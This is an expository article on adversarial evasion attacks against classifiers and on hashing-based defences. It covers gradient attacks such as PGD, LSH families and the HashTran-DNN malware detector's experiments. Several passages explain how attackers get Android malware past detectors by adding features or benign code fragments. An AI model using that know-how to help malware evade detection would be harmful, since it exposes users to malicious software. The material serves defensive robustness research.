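# Locality-sensitive hashing as a defence against evasion attacks

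## Evasion attacks and defences that transform the input

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier mislabels it, but leaves the classifier itself unchanged. The classifier might name the object in a photograph or sort phone apps into benign and malicious. Such attacks are older than today's neural networks. As Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) recall in *More Is Never Less*, Lowd and Meek showed more than twenty years ago that spammers could get past filters by adding a few "good words" typical of legitimate mail. Some of the defences proposed since then hash every input before classifying it. They use locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), which picks hash functions at random from a family under which close inputs share a value more often than distant ones. The designers hope that hashing will remove small malicious changes.

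### Two examples

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a pattern too faint for a person to notice to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it "gibbon" instead of "panda". The pattern changed no colour value by more than 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint this example.

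Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change is enough by starting with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates and $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 coordinates, so at $\varepsilon = 0.007$ the sum increases by about $1{,}050m$. Neural networks are not linear, but the researchers argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

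Malware differs because its features are usually yes-or-no facts, such as whether an app requests access to the camera. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) worked with DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that describes each app by 545,333 such facts, nearly all of them "no". The attacker cannot change these facts freely. As *REPLICANT* (2026) explains, changing a 0 ("no") to a 1 ("yes") means adding the corresponding code or permission to the app, while changing a 1 to a 0 may break the function that makes the malware useful. Grosse and colleagues therefore allowed only additions, and only in the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions, where each addition takes one extra line. With at most 20 additions, they got roughly 60 to 80 percent of the malware past most of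 their networks.

### Distances and budgets

Both attacks limit how far the input may move, and this limit is called the perturbation budget. Let $x$ be an input that the classifier $F$ labels correctly as $y$, let $d$ be a distance and let $\varepsilon$ be the budget. An adversarial input is any $x'$ with $d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$ and $F(x') \ne y$. A budget is meaningful only for a specified distance, and four distances account for almost all those used in this literature.

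| Distance | What it measures | Value when $k$ binary features flip |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming, or $\ell_0$ | how many coordinates differ | $k$ |
| $\ell_1$ | the sum of the absolute changes | $k$ |
| $\ell_2$ | the square root of the sum of squared changes (ordinary straight-line distance) | $\sqrt{k}$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | the largest change in any one coordinate | 1 |

Work on images mostly uses $\ell_\infty$, which lets the attacker change every pixel by a small amount. That distance is useless on binary features because it is 1 whether the attacker flips one feature or a thousand, so Grosse and colleagues switched to $\ell_1$. On binary vectors, $\ell_1$ equals Hamming distance, so a malware attacker's budget is the number of features they may change. In the competition that *DeepTrust* (2025) describes, the organisers scored detectors at budgets of 25, 50 and 100 changes, on vectors of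 up to 1,461,078 features.

### How a gradient attack finds an adversarial input

Trying every $x'$ within the budget is hopeless for anything the size of a photograph. The usual shortcut relies on the loss $L$, the number that training pushes down, which is large when the classifier's output is far from the correct label. The attacker pushes it up instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made one version of this search, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget it runs as follows:

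1. Start from a random point within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each coordinate the rate at which the loss would rise if that coordinate grew.
3. Move every coordinate by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any coordinate that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. This is the projection.
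5. Repeat from step 2, and after a set number of rounds start again from another random point.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the clipping,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right).$$

A single step of size $\varepsilon$ from $x$ itself is the "fast gradient sign method" that produced the gibbon example. For binary features, Grosse and colleagues used a similar method that adds the absent feature whose gradient points most strongly towards "benign", recomputes the gradients, and repeats until the label flips or the budget runs out.

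Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. Their experiments used ordinary image networks, where step 2 returns a useful direction, but putting a hash in front of the network can prevent this.

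### What the attacker knows

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends specifying a threat model for every defence, covering the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Papers differ most in the knowledge they assume. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The grey-box attacker in *HashTran-DNN* (Li, Baral and colleagues, 2018) falls between the two, knowing the training data, the feature set and perhaps some facts about the architecture. If a defence is randomised, the threat model must also specify what the attacker knows about the randomness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the white-box attacker knows the distribution of any randomness at test time but not the actual draw. For a random hash,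 this means the attacker knows the hash family but not which function was drawn from it.

An attacker who does not have the target's weights can still use gradients by training a surrogate model, attacking it, and submitting the result to the target. This works because an adversarial input that fools one classifier often fools others, even those with different architectures or training sets. Li and colleagues used a surrogate to alter 496 malicious apps, then tested them on an undefended network with the same architecture. Under one gradient attack, the network still recognised 51 percent of the apps when the attack could add at most 10 features, 11 percent when the limit was 20, and less than 1 percent when it was 30.

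Evasion attacks can also work without gradients. Herzog and colleagues attacked Android malware detectors by adding up to 100 code fragments from benign apps to each malicious one. Excluding detectors whose score can never fall when features are added, fragments picked at random without knowing the feature set caused 62 percent of the previously detected malware to be classified as benign, on average. An attacker who knew the feature set but still picked at random reached 83 percent. One who could also query the detector's score, and kept a fragment only if the score dropped, reached 90 percent, and a white-box attacker reached 96 percent. A second query-based attack reached only 61 percent, so more knowledge doesn't help every method. A defence that only obscures gradients would leave most of these attacks working.

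Attacks also differ in whether they take the defence into account. A non-adaptive attack is built for the undefended classifier and then tried on the defended one. An adaptive attack targets the defence itself. Under the 2019 guidelines, adaptive attacks are a basic requirement, and the attacker is given the full system from end to end.

### Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy

The quantity that all of this aims at is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. For $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$,

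$$R_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\left\{\, i : F(x') = y_i \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(x_i, x') \le \varepsilon \,\right\}.$$

Robust accuracy $R_\varepsilon$ is hard to measure because it counts an input only if the classifier labels it correctly under every perturbation within the budget. A successful attack shows that an input doesn't count, but a failed attack may mean either that the input is safe or that the attack was too weak. The share of inputs that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on $R_\varepsilon$. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given input, so the share of inputs with both a correct label and a certificate is a lower bound. For example, if an attack fools a classifier on 400 of 1,000 images and certificates cover 350 of the rest, robust accuracy lies between 35 and 60 percent, with 250 images undecided.

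Either bound can be loose. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of image defences, reports only upper bounds because certificates often underestimate robustness badly, particularly for models not trained for certification. It also warns that a badly chosen step size or too few iterations in the attack can make a model look more robust than it is. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) tightened the upper bound by running four different attacks and counting an input as lost if any of them succeeded. On more than 50 models from 35 published defences, this often gave a lower robustness figure than the original paper had reported. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while defending it requires showing that no attack can succeed.

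Herzog and colleagues built a malware detector that turns each feature into a list of numbers, keeps the largest value in each position, and combines these maxima with non-negative weights. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but cannot lower one, so the malware score never falls, and a flagged app stays flagged whatever the attacker adds. This proof covers only added features. The detector's F1 score, which balances missed malware against false alarms, was 38.4, compared with 48.1 for the same design without the restriction on weights.

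### Putting a transformation first

The main way to make the classifier itself more robust is adversarial training, in which the defender trains it on adversarial inputs. *REPLICANT* describes this as one of the few defences that have held up in experiments. However, it takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to attack the model repeatedly during training. It takes less computation to apply a transformation $T$ to the input $x$ and then classify the result as $F(T(x))$, where $F$ is the classifier.

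Transforming the input is attractive because $F$ must return the same label for $x$ and $x'$ whenever $T(x') = T(x)$, however fragile $F$ is. A transformation that satisfied this equality for every $x'$ within the budget would amount to a certificate for $x$. If $T(x') \ne T(x)$, the labels are not guaranteed to match, and $T$ may even have enlarged the difference between the inputs.

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reasoned that images carry far more detail than a classifier needs and that attackers can exploit the surplus. One of their squeezers rounds every pixel to fewer levels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), they rounded each pixel to pure black or white with a cutoff at 0.5. Accuracy on clean digits fell only from 99.43 to 99.33 percent. Against one strong $\ell_\infty$ attack, rounding raised accuracy from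 0 to 100 percent. This result is partly due to the data, because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, and a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 keeps its rounded value under any change smaller than 0.3.

The same rounding did not help against an $\ell_0$ attack by the same designers, where accuracy stayed at 0 percent. That attack changes few pixels, but by large amounts that carry them across the cutoff. Xu and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker can exploit pixels near the cutoff. By setting each pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, the attacker can make an image that looks uniformly grey but becomes any chosen black-and-white picture after rounding, because $T$ turns a difference of 0.02 into a difference of 1.

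For this reason they did not recommend rounding as a defence on its own. They used it in a detector, which compares the network's output on the original image with its output on squeezed versions and rejects the image if the two differ too much. Against non-adaptive attacks, the detector caught 98 percent of successful adversarial digits. They then tried an adaptive attack by Warren He and co-workers that searches for images on which the outputs agree. It evaded the detector 68 percent of the time with no limit on the perturbation, but only 1 percent of the time once they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel. The 1 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because clipping the result of an unlimited search is a poor substitute for searching within the limit.

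Xu and colleagues also tried choosing the cutoff at random, which reduced the unlimited attack's success rate from 68 to 17 percent. When the attacker prepared for three possible cutoffs at once, the success rate rose to about 47 percent, so the randomness helped, but much less than it first appeared to.

Li and colleagues objected to feature squeezing because rounding has no use on malware features, which are already 0 or 1. They used a locality-sensitive hash as $T$ instead and trained the network on the hashed values. They tested grey-box attackers, who worked through a surrogate, and left white-box attacks to future research. That gap matters because a hash, like rounding, is constant over regions of inputs and jumps at their borders. Its gradient is therefore zero or undefined, and PGD can fail for that reason alone while adversarial inputs remain within the budget, an effect known as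 gradient masking. High accuracy under attack could mean either that hashing removes the adversarial inputs or that it only makes them harder to find.

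## What locality-sensitive hashing guarantees

*Approximate Nearest Neighbors* (Indyk and Motwani, 1998) proposed LSH for nearest-neighbour search, the task of finding which of many stored points lies closest to a new one. Comparing the new point with every stored point is slow, and for points with many coordinates the cleverer methods of the time were hardly faster. Indyk and Motwani settled for finding a point that is close enough, using hash functions that tend to put near points in the same bucket. A search then has to examine only the points that share a bucket with the new one. Later defences borrow their guarantee from this setting, in which nobody was choosing inputs to defeat the hash.

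### The definition

A hash family is a set of functions from inputs to buckets, with a rule for drawing one function $h$ at random. As Har-Peled, Indyk and Motwani (2012), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor*, set it up, a family is $(r, cr, p_1, p_2)$-sensitive for a distance $d$ if every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$ satisfies two conditions:

- if $d(x,y) \le r$, then $\Pr[h(x) = h(y)] \ge p_1$;
- if $d(x,y) > cr$, then $\Pr[h(x) = h(y)] \le p_2$.

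Two inputs count as close if they are within distance $r$ of each other, and as far apart if their distance exceeds $cr$, where $c > 1$. A close pair collides with probability at least $p_1$, and a far pair with probability at most $p_2$. The definition sets no bound on the collision probability for distances between $r$ and $cr$. The hash family is useful only if $p_1 > p_2$.

For a defence, $r$ corresponds to the perturbation budget, and the designer wants $p_1$ near 1. But a function that sends every input to the same bucket has $p_1 = 1$, and its output gives the classifier no way to tell inputs apart. The bound $p_2$ on collisions between distant inputs excludes such a function.

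The probability is over the random draw of $h$, for a pair of inputs chosen beforehand. After the draw, two given inputs either share a bucket or they don't. The usual analysis of LSH search therefore assumes that queries do not depend on the answers to earlier ones, as Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024) point out in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*.

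Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, uses a neater variant in which the collision probability equals a similarity score between 0 and 1:

$$\Pr[h(x) = h(y)] = \mathrm{sim}(x,y).$$

Charikar proves that a similarity score can have such a family only if $1 - \mathrm{sim}$ obeys the triangle inequality. This is because if $h$ separates $x$ from $z$, it must also separate any third input $y$ from at least one of them. Dice's coefficient, a common score for comparing sets, fails this test, so it has no such family. It divides the size of the overlap by the average size of the two sets, so $\{a\}$ and $\{a,b\}$ score 2/3, as do $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b\}$, while $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ score 0. The corresponding distances are 1/3, 1/3 and 1, and the first two add up to less than the third.

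### Collision probabilities

**Bit sampling** is the simplest family. It applies to binary vectors with $n$ coordinates and Hamming distance, and each hash function returns one coordinate, $h_i(x) = x_i$, with $i$ drawn uniformly at random. If $x$ and $y$ differ in $k$ coordinates, they agree in the other $n - k$, and they collide exactly when $i$ is one of those. Hence

$$\Pr[h(x) = h(y)] = \frac{n-k}{n} = 1 - \frac{d(x,y)}{n}.$$

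The family is therefore $(r, cr, 1 - r/n, 1 - cr/n)$-sensitive.

**The random-hyperplane hash**, or SimHash, works on vectors of real numbers. It draws a vector $a$ whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers and returns 1 if $a \cdot x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. For two vectors at an angle $\theta$, in radians, Charikar gives

$$\Pr[h(x) = h(y)] = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi},$$

a fact that Goemans and Williamson had already used in an algorithm for splitting graphs. To see why it holds, take the plane that contains $x$ and $y$. Only the part of $a$ that lies in this plane affects the two signs, and since a Gaussian vector favours no direction, that part is equally likely to point anywhere around the circle. The hyperplane cuts the plane in a line through the origin, at right angles to that part of $a$. All directions of this line, from 0 to 180 degrees, are equally likely, and the line separates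 $x$ from $y$ for a range of directions exactly $\theta$ wide. Two vectors 10 degrees apart thus collide with probability $170/180$, or about 0.94.

This hash does not depend on a vector's length, so doubling every pixel value does not change it. A perturbation budget in $\ell_2$ distance therefore has to be converted into an angle first. If $\delta < \lVert x \rVert_2$, a perturbation of length $\delta$ can turn the vector $x$ by at most $\arcsin(\delta / \lVert x \rVert_2)$.

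**A randomly shifted grid** divides space into cubes of side $w$ and maps each point $x$ to the cube that contains it. Har-Peled and colleagues use it to prepare points for their search algorithm. In any one coordinate, a border falls between $x_i$ and $y_i$ with probability $|x_i - y_i|/w$ if $|x_i - y_i| \le w$. The probability that a border separates the points in at least one coordinate is at most the sum of these probabilities, so the two points share a cube with probability at least $1 - \lVert x - y \rVert_1 / w$.

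**A p-stable projection** cuts a single random line into segments instead. In Datar, Immorlica and colleagues (2004), in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Scheme Based on p-Stable Distributions*, the hash is

$$h(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{a \cdot x + b}{w} \right\rfloor,$$

where $b$ is a uniformly random offset between 0 and $w$. The entries of $a$ come from a p-stable distribution, which means that a weighted sum of independent draws behaves like a single draw multiplied by the $\ell_p$ length of the weights. The Gaussian distribution has this property for $p = 2$ and the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution for $p = 1$. If $x$ and $y$ are a distance $s$ apart, their projections are therefore $s|Z|$ apart, where $Z$ is one draw from the distribution. A gap of $t < w$ survives the cutting with probability $1 - t/w$, and averaging over all gaps gives

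$$\Pr[h(x) = h(y)] = \int_0^w \frac{1}{s}\, f\!\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)\left(1 - \frac{t}{w}\right) dt,$$

with $f$ the density of $|Z|$. This probability falls steadily as $s$ grows. In the Gaussian case it is 0.37 when the segments are as wide as the distance between the points, 0.80 when they are four times as wide, and 0.92 when they are ten times as wide.

The choice between these hashes matters a great deal for images. Suppose an attacker changes each of a photograph's 150,528 coordinates by 0.007. The $\ell_1$ distance is about 1,054, and a grid of width 1 is practically certain to put the two images in different cubes, even though each coordinate has a 99.3 percent chance of staying in the same interval. The $\ell_2$ distance is only 2.7, so a Gaussian projection with segments 11 wide puts both images in the same segment with probability 0.80. If pixel values are around 0.5 on a scale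 from 0 to 1, the angle between the two image vectors is at most 0.8 degrees, and a random hyperplane separates them with probability below 1 in 200.

**MinHash** compares sets. It puts all possible elements in a random order and returns whichever element of the set comes first. For two sets $A$ and $B$, consider the first element of $A \cup B$ in that order. If it belongs to both sets, both hashes return it. If it belongs to only one, the other set must return something else. Every element of the union is equally likely to come first, so

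$$\Pr[h(A) = h(B)] = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets. Andrei Broder and co-workers devised the method to weed near-duplicate pages out of the AltaVista search engine. Its output is the name of an element, which a neural network cannot sensibly read as a quantity. Charikar describes a remedy that works for any LSH family: map each output to a random bit, which raises the collision probability from $\mathrm{sim}$ to $(1 + \mathrm{sim})/2$.

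The table shows all five hashes applied to one example, a malware app with 50 of the 545,333 features in the DREBIN collection. The attacker adds 20 more features.

| Hash | What it compares | Collision probability | After adding 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit sampling | Hamming distance | $1 - d(x,y)/n$ | 0.99996 |
| Random hyperplane | angle $\theta$ | $1 - \theta/\pi$ | 0.82 |
| Shifted grid | $\ell_1$ distance | at least $1 - \lVert x-y \rVert_1/w$ | at least 0.80 for $w = 100$ |
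| Gaussian projection | $\ell_2$ distance | the integral above | 0.80 for $w = 18$ |
| MinHash | Jaccard similarity | $\lvert A \cap B\rvert / \lvert A \cup B\rvert$ | 0.71 |

Bit sampling looks far more stable than the rest because it counts every feature that both versions lack as an agreement, but this also means it barely distinguishes apps that share no features. Two such apps with 50 features each differ in 100 coordinates, yet bit sampling gives them the same value with probability 0.9998, whereas MinHash never does.

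### Joining K functions and keeping L hashes

A single hash function with such a small gap between close and far pairs is of little use for search. Indyk and Motwani widened the gap in two steps. They first joined $K$ independently drawn functions into one stricter hash,

$$g(x) = (h_1(x), \ldots, h_K(x)),$$

so that two inputs share a bucket only if all $K$ values agree. A pair with collision probability $p$ under one function has collision probability $p^K$ under $g$. This hurts far pairs much more than close ones, but close pairs now miss each other too often. To make up for it, they drew $L$ such hashes and kept them side by side, each with its own set of buckets. A search looks in all $L$ buckets that contain the new point and succeeds if a close point is in any of them. The probability of at least one match is

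$$1 - (1 - p^K)^L.$$

With $K = 10$ and $L = 20$, the numbers are:

| $p$ for one function | One joined hash matches | At least one of 20 matches | All 20 match | Average number of the 20 that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.819 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.134 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 1.000 | below 0.0001 | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1.000 | below 0.0001 | 13.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.897 | below 0.0001 | 17.9 |
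| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.019 | below 0.0001 | 20.0 |

The third column shows that search benefits because pairs with similarity 0.9 almost always share at least one of the 20 hashes, while pairs with similarity 0.5 almost never do. The last two columns are the relevant ones for a classifier that takes all 20 hashes as input, because it also receives the hashes that changed.

Har-Peled and colleagues choose $K$ and $L$ by formula. For $N$ stored points they take $K = \lceil \log_{1/p_2} N \rceil$, which makes a far point share a given bucket with probability at most $1/N$, and $L = N^\rho / p_1$, where

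$$\rho = \frac{\log(1/p_1)}{\log(1/p_2)}.$$

For bit sampling, $\rho$ is at most $1/c$. For a million vectors of 1,000 bits, with 50 differing bits counted as close and more than 100 as far, $p_1 = 0.95$, $p_2 = 0.9$, $K = 132$ and $L = 878$. A stored point at distance 50 then shares at least one bucket with the new point with probability about 0.63. The search stops after examining $3L$ points, which here is 2,634 instead of a million. Repeating the search with freshly drawn hashes raises the chance of success.

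### Cryptographic hashes, learned hashes and rounding

Unlike LSH, a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find any two files that collide. Changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its SHA-256 value, so a classifier trained on such values could learn nothing that carries over from one input to a similar one. In LSH, collisions are intentional, as *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper's system for training neural networks on private data uses these collisions to look up an input in a table of hashed neurons and find the few worth computing, in layers with up to hundreds of thousands of neurons.

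Learned hashing fits the hash function to data, for example so that images with the same label get similar codes. This often works better for retrieval than drawing a function at random from a family. But training produces a single fixed function, so without a random draw there is no $p_1$ that holds for every close pair. Whether a new pair collides depends on the function learned from the training data.

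Rounding is closer to LSH, since a grid hash is rounding with randomly placed borders. Xu and colleagues' fixed cutoff of 0.5 always separates pixel values of 0.49 and 0.51, while a randomly shifted grid of width 1 separates them in only 2 percent of draws. Plain rounding therefore has no useful $p_1$, however small the distance, because some close pairs always straddle a border. A random grid has a useful $p_1$ only as an average over its possible positions. Once a position is drawn, the borders are fixed and some close pairs straddle them too.

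### Which of these hashes have a gradient

Bit sampling stands apart from the other families in one more way. Drawing $m$ coordinates amounts to multiplying the input by a matrix $S$ with $m$ rows, each of which has a single 1 and is otherwise 0:

$$T(x) = Sx.$$

This map is linear and only copies coordinates. If a network reads $Sx$, the gradient of its loss with respect to the input is $S^{\top} \nabla_z L$, where $z = Sx$. A gradient attack thus gets the exact slope for every sampled coordinate. It gets zero for unsampled coordinates, which is correct because changing them doesn't affect the label. This hash would not hinder Grosse and colleagues' attack on malware detectors, which treats the yes-or-no features as real numbers while it computes gradients.

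The hyperplane, grid and projection hashes are piecewise-constant maps. A random hyperplane splits the input space into two halves and gives all points in each half the same value. The projection (p-stable) hash does the same with parallel slabs, and the grid hash with cubes. Joining several hash functions cuts these regions into smaller ones, but the hash is still constant inside each. If a network's only inputs are these hash values, the chain rule makes its gradient with respect to the original input zero, so PGD does not move that input. MinHash takes sets rather than vectors, so it has no derivative.

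### The argument for the defence

The case for putting a random hash $T$ in front of a classifier $F$, as Li and colleagues did in HashTran-DNN, has four steps.

1. A small change rarely alters the hash. For an input $x$ and a perturbed input $x'$ within the budget, $T(x') = T(x)$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of $T$, where $\delta$ is small.
2. The classifier reads only the hash, so the label of $x$ is $F(T(x))$.
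3. An unaltered hash therefore means an unaltered label: if $T(x') = T(x)$, then $F(T(x')) = F(T(x))$.
4. So small changes rarely alter the label. The labels of $x$ and $x'$ agree with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

The second step is true by construction, and the third follows from it for any classifier. Only the first step involves numerical values. If $T$ consists of $m$ independently drawn functions, each with collision probability at least $p_1$ for changes within the budget, then $1 - \delta = p_1^m$. For 20 added features in the DREBIN collection, $1 - \delta$ is 0.96 with 1,000 sampled bits and 0.03 with 100,000, although on average fewer than four of the 100,000 bits change.

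Designers who want a long and informative hash can fall back on a weaker version, which lets a few entries change and asks the classifier to tolerate it:

1. A small change alters only a few of the $m$ entries of the hash. The average number is at most $m(1 - p_1)$, and since the entries come from independent draws, the actual number is seldom much larger.
2. The classifier reads only the hash.
3. The classifier gives the same label to $T(x)$ and to every hash that differs from it in at most $t$ entries.
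4. So small changes rarely alter the label, provided that $t$ is comfortably above $m(1 - p_1)$.

Charikar relies on the same regularity when estimating how similar two vectors are by counting the bits in which their hashes differ. With 256 random hyperplanes and a perturbation that turns the input by 5 degrees, the whole hash stays the same in fewer than one draw in a thousand. On average, though, only about 7 of the 256 bits flip, and more than 15 flip in roughly one draw in 400. A classifier that tolerates any 15 flipped bits would therefore keep its label for this pair of inputs in more than 99 percent of draws. In this version the third step no longer follows from the second, because it requires the classifier itself to be robust to any change in the hash up to a Hamming distance of $t$ bits.

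## Classifiers trained on hashed inputs

HashTran-DNN, the malware detector that Li and colleagues presented in 2018, relies on the weaker version of this argument, that a small change should leave most of the hash intact and the network should tolerate the changes to the rest. The researchers built one version with a hash that copies randomly sampled bits and another with a hash that passes such bits through small decision trees. The tree version resisted attacks far better in their experiments, although plain bit sampling scores better on the quantity in their robustness theorem.

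### The hash matrix

HashTran-DNN represents an app as a vector of $n$ yes-or-no features, which a hashing layer turns into a binary matrix with $L$ rows. In the bit-sampling version, which Li and colleagues call LSH, each row holds $K$ coordinates of the vector, drawn at random with replacement. $K$ and $L$ have the same meaning as in nearest-neighbour search, but the network takes all $L$ rows as input, including any that the attacker has altered. Each row feeds its own group of neurons in the first hidden layer, so if an attack leaves a row unchanged, the output of its group is unchanged too. Later layers combine the groups.

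The defender draws the coordinates once, before training, and uses the same ones for every app, because the network has to learn what each position in the matrix means.

The researchers saw two weaknesses in bit sampling. It is linear, which is the property that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial inputs, and its hash values become correlated when nearly all features are 0. Their alternative, locality-nonlinear hashing (LNH), works as follows:

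1. Draw $m$ coordinates at random.
2. Train a decision tree to separate malware from benign apps using only those $m$ bits. The tree asks three yes-or-no questions on the way to a leaf, so it has 8 leaves and at most 7 different questions.
3. For a given app, write 1 for the leaf it reaches and 0 for the other seven.
4. Do this for $K$ trees and join their outputs into one row of $8K$ bits.
5. Repeat the whole procedure for each of the $L$ rows.

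With $K = 32$ and $L = 64$, this takes 2,048 trees and produces a matrix of 64 rows and 256 columns. Each tree sends whole regions of inputs to the same leaf, so LNH is a piecewise-constant map. It is also partly a learned hash, since the trees' splits are learned from labelled data, so its collision probabilities no longer depend only on the random draw. Li and colleagues knew of evidence that adversarial inputs made for other models can fool a single decision tree. They expected a forest to be safer if each tree learned from its own random subset of features.

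### The autoencoder

The third component is a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore a clean hash matrix from one in which some entries have been flipped. It shares its first layers with the classifier, and the two train together on the loss

$$L_C + \lambda L_D,$$

where $L_C$ penalises wrong labels, $L_D$ penalises poor restoration and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The share of entries to flip comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $10/n$, with negative values set to 0. About half the training matrices therefore get no flips at all. For a bit-sampling matrix with 16,384 entries and the 13,596 features used in the experiments, one standard deviation is 12 flips, which is also the average number that 10 changed features would cause. But the training flips land at random, while an attacker chooses the features, and every copy of a changed feature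 flips at once.

After training, the autoencoder also acts as a filter. If it restores an app's matrix badly, HashTran-DNN rejects the app as adversarial without passing it to the classifier. The researchers set the rejection threshold so that 99.9 percent of unaltered validation apps passed.

### What the two theorems prove

Suppose the attacker changes $\varepsilon$ of the $n$ features. Theorem 1 concerns the average number of rows that stay exactly the same:

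$$\mathbb{E}[\text{unchanged rows}] = L\,p^K, \qquad p = \begin{cases} 1 - \varepsilon/n & \text{for bit sampling,} \\ (1 - \varepsilon/n)^m & \text{for LNH.} \end{cases}$$

A defender can keep at least $\Theta$ rows unchanged on average by choosing $K \le \ln(\Theta/L)/\ln p$. For bit sampling with 13,596 features, 10 changes and 256 rows, any $K$ up to 335 keeps at least 200 rows unchanged on average.

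Theorem 1 establishes only one of the two properties needed for robust classification, though Li and colleagues conclude that it is enough. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020), a survey of attacks and defences, calls these properties "representation robustness", which means that similar files get similar representations with high probability, and "classification robustness", which means that similar representations get the same label. Theorem 1 establishes the first, but it does not limit how much a single altered row can change the network's output.

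The HashTran-DNN paper briefly mentions a version with a separate linear classifier for each row and another linear classifier on top to combine their outputs. If the outputs were instead combined by a plain majority vote over 256 rows, each row's influence would be limited, and 23 altered rows could overturn a label only when the winning margin was 46 votes or less. Reasoning of this kind can lead to a certificate. The network tested in the paper has no such limit, because it can give a few rows most of the weight.

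Theorem 2 is about accuracy on ordinary apps. The researchers wanted to prove that a network reading the hash gives the same label as one reading the raw features, found this difficult, and settled for a statement about distances. With $\bar d$ for the fraction of positions in which two vectors differ, and $H$ for the hash that produces one row, it states that for some $\kappa > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\bar d(H(x_1), H(x_2)) - \bar d(x_1, x_2)\right|\,\right] \le \kappa.$$

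Both distances lie between 0 and 1, so $\kappa = 1$ works for any hash. The proof also shows that doubling $K$ never makes the average distortion worse, but it does this by averaging more independent draws, and the same argument would hold for a hash that preserved distances badly. The evidence for HashTran-DNN's accuracy therefore comes from the experiments.

### The experiment

Li and colleagues took 49,829 malicious and 48,406 benign Android apps from Koodous, a platform for malware analysis. The apps had 519,550 features between them. The researchers dropped features that occurred fewer than 15 times, which left 13,596. An attacker could add 11,863 of these without breaking the app. The researchers trained on 78,588 apps and kept 14,735 for testing.

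The grey-box attacker works through a surrogate, here an ordinary network with three hidden layers and no hashing. The researchers picked 500 malicious apps that the surrogate recognised, and managed to alter and repackage 496 of them with each of four attacks:

- **JSMA** (Jacobian-based saliency map attack) adds the features whose gradients most favour the benign label.
- **GD-KDE** (gradient descent with kernel density estimation) also follows gradients, but is drawn towards regions where benign apps are common.
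- **CW**, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The researchers rounded its result to the nearest permitted set of features.
- **Mimicry** copies features from benign apps. For each malicious app the researchers tried 60 benign models and kept the version that fooled the surrogate best.

The first three attacks were limited to 10, 20 and 30 added features, while mimicry had no limit. To check that the altered apps were still malware, the researchers ran 23 of them in a sandbox and submitted them to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs. At least ten of those programs flagged each app.

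The table gives accuracy in percent, with a budget of 10 for the first three attacks. The LSH rows use $K = 128$ and $L = 256$, and the LNH rows use $K = 32$, $L = 64$ and $m = 116$.

| Network | Unaltered test apps | JSMA | GD-KDE | CW | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.5 | 58.4 | 51.1 | 57.3 | 13.0 |
| LSH | 92.1 | 64.1 | 60.7 | 71.2 | 52.9 |
| LNH | 91.7 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 74.1 |
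| LSH with autoencoder | 92.3 | 94.4 | 89.9 | 92.1 | 88.3 |
| LNH with autoencoder | 91.7 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 92.9 |
| Random feature nullification | 91.9 | 68.7 | 68.4 | 70.9 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial training | 92.2 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 85.4 |

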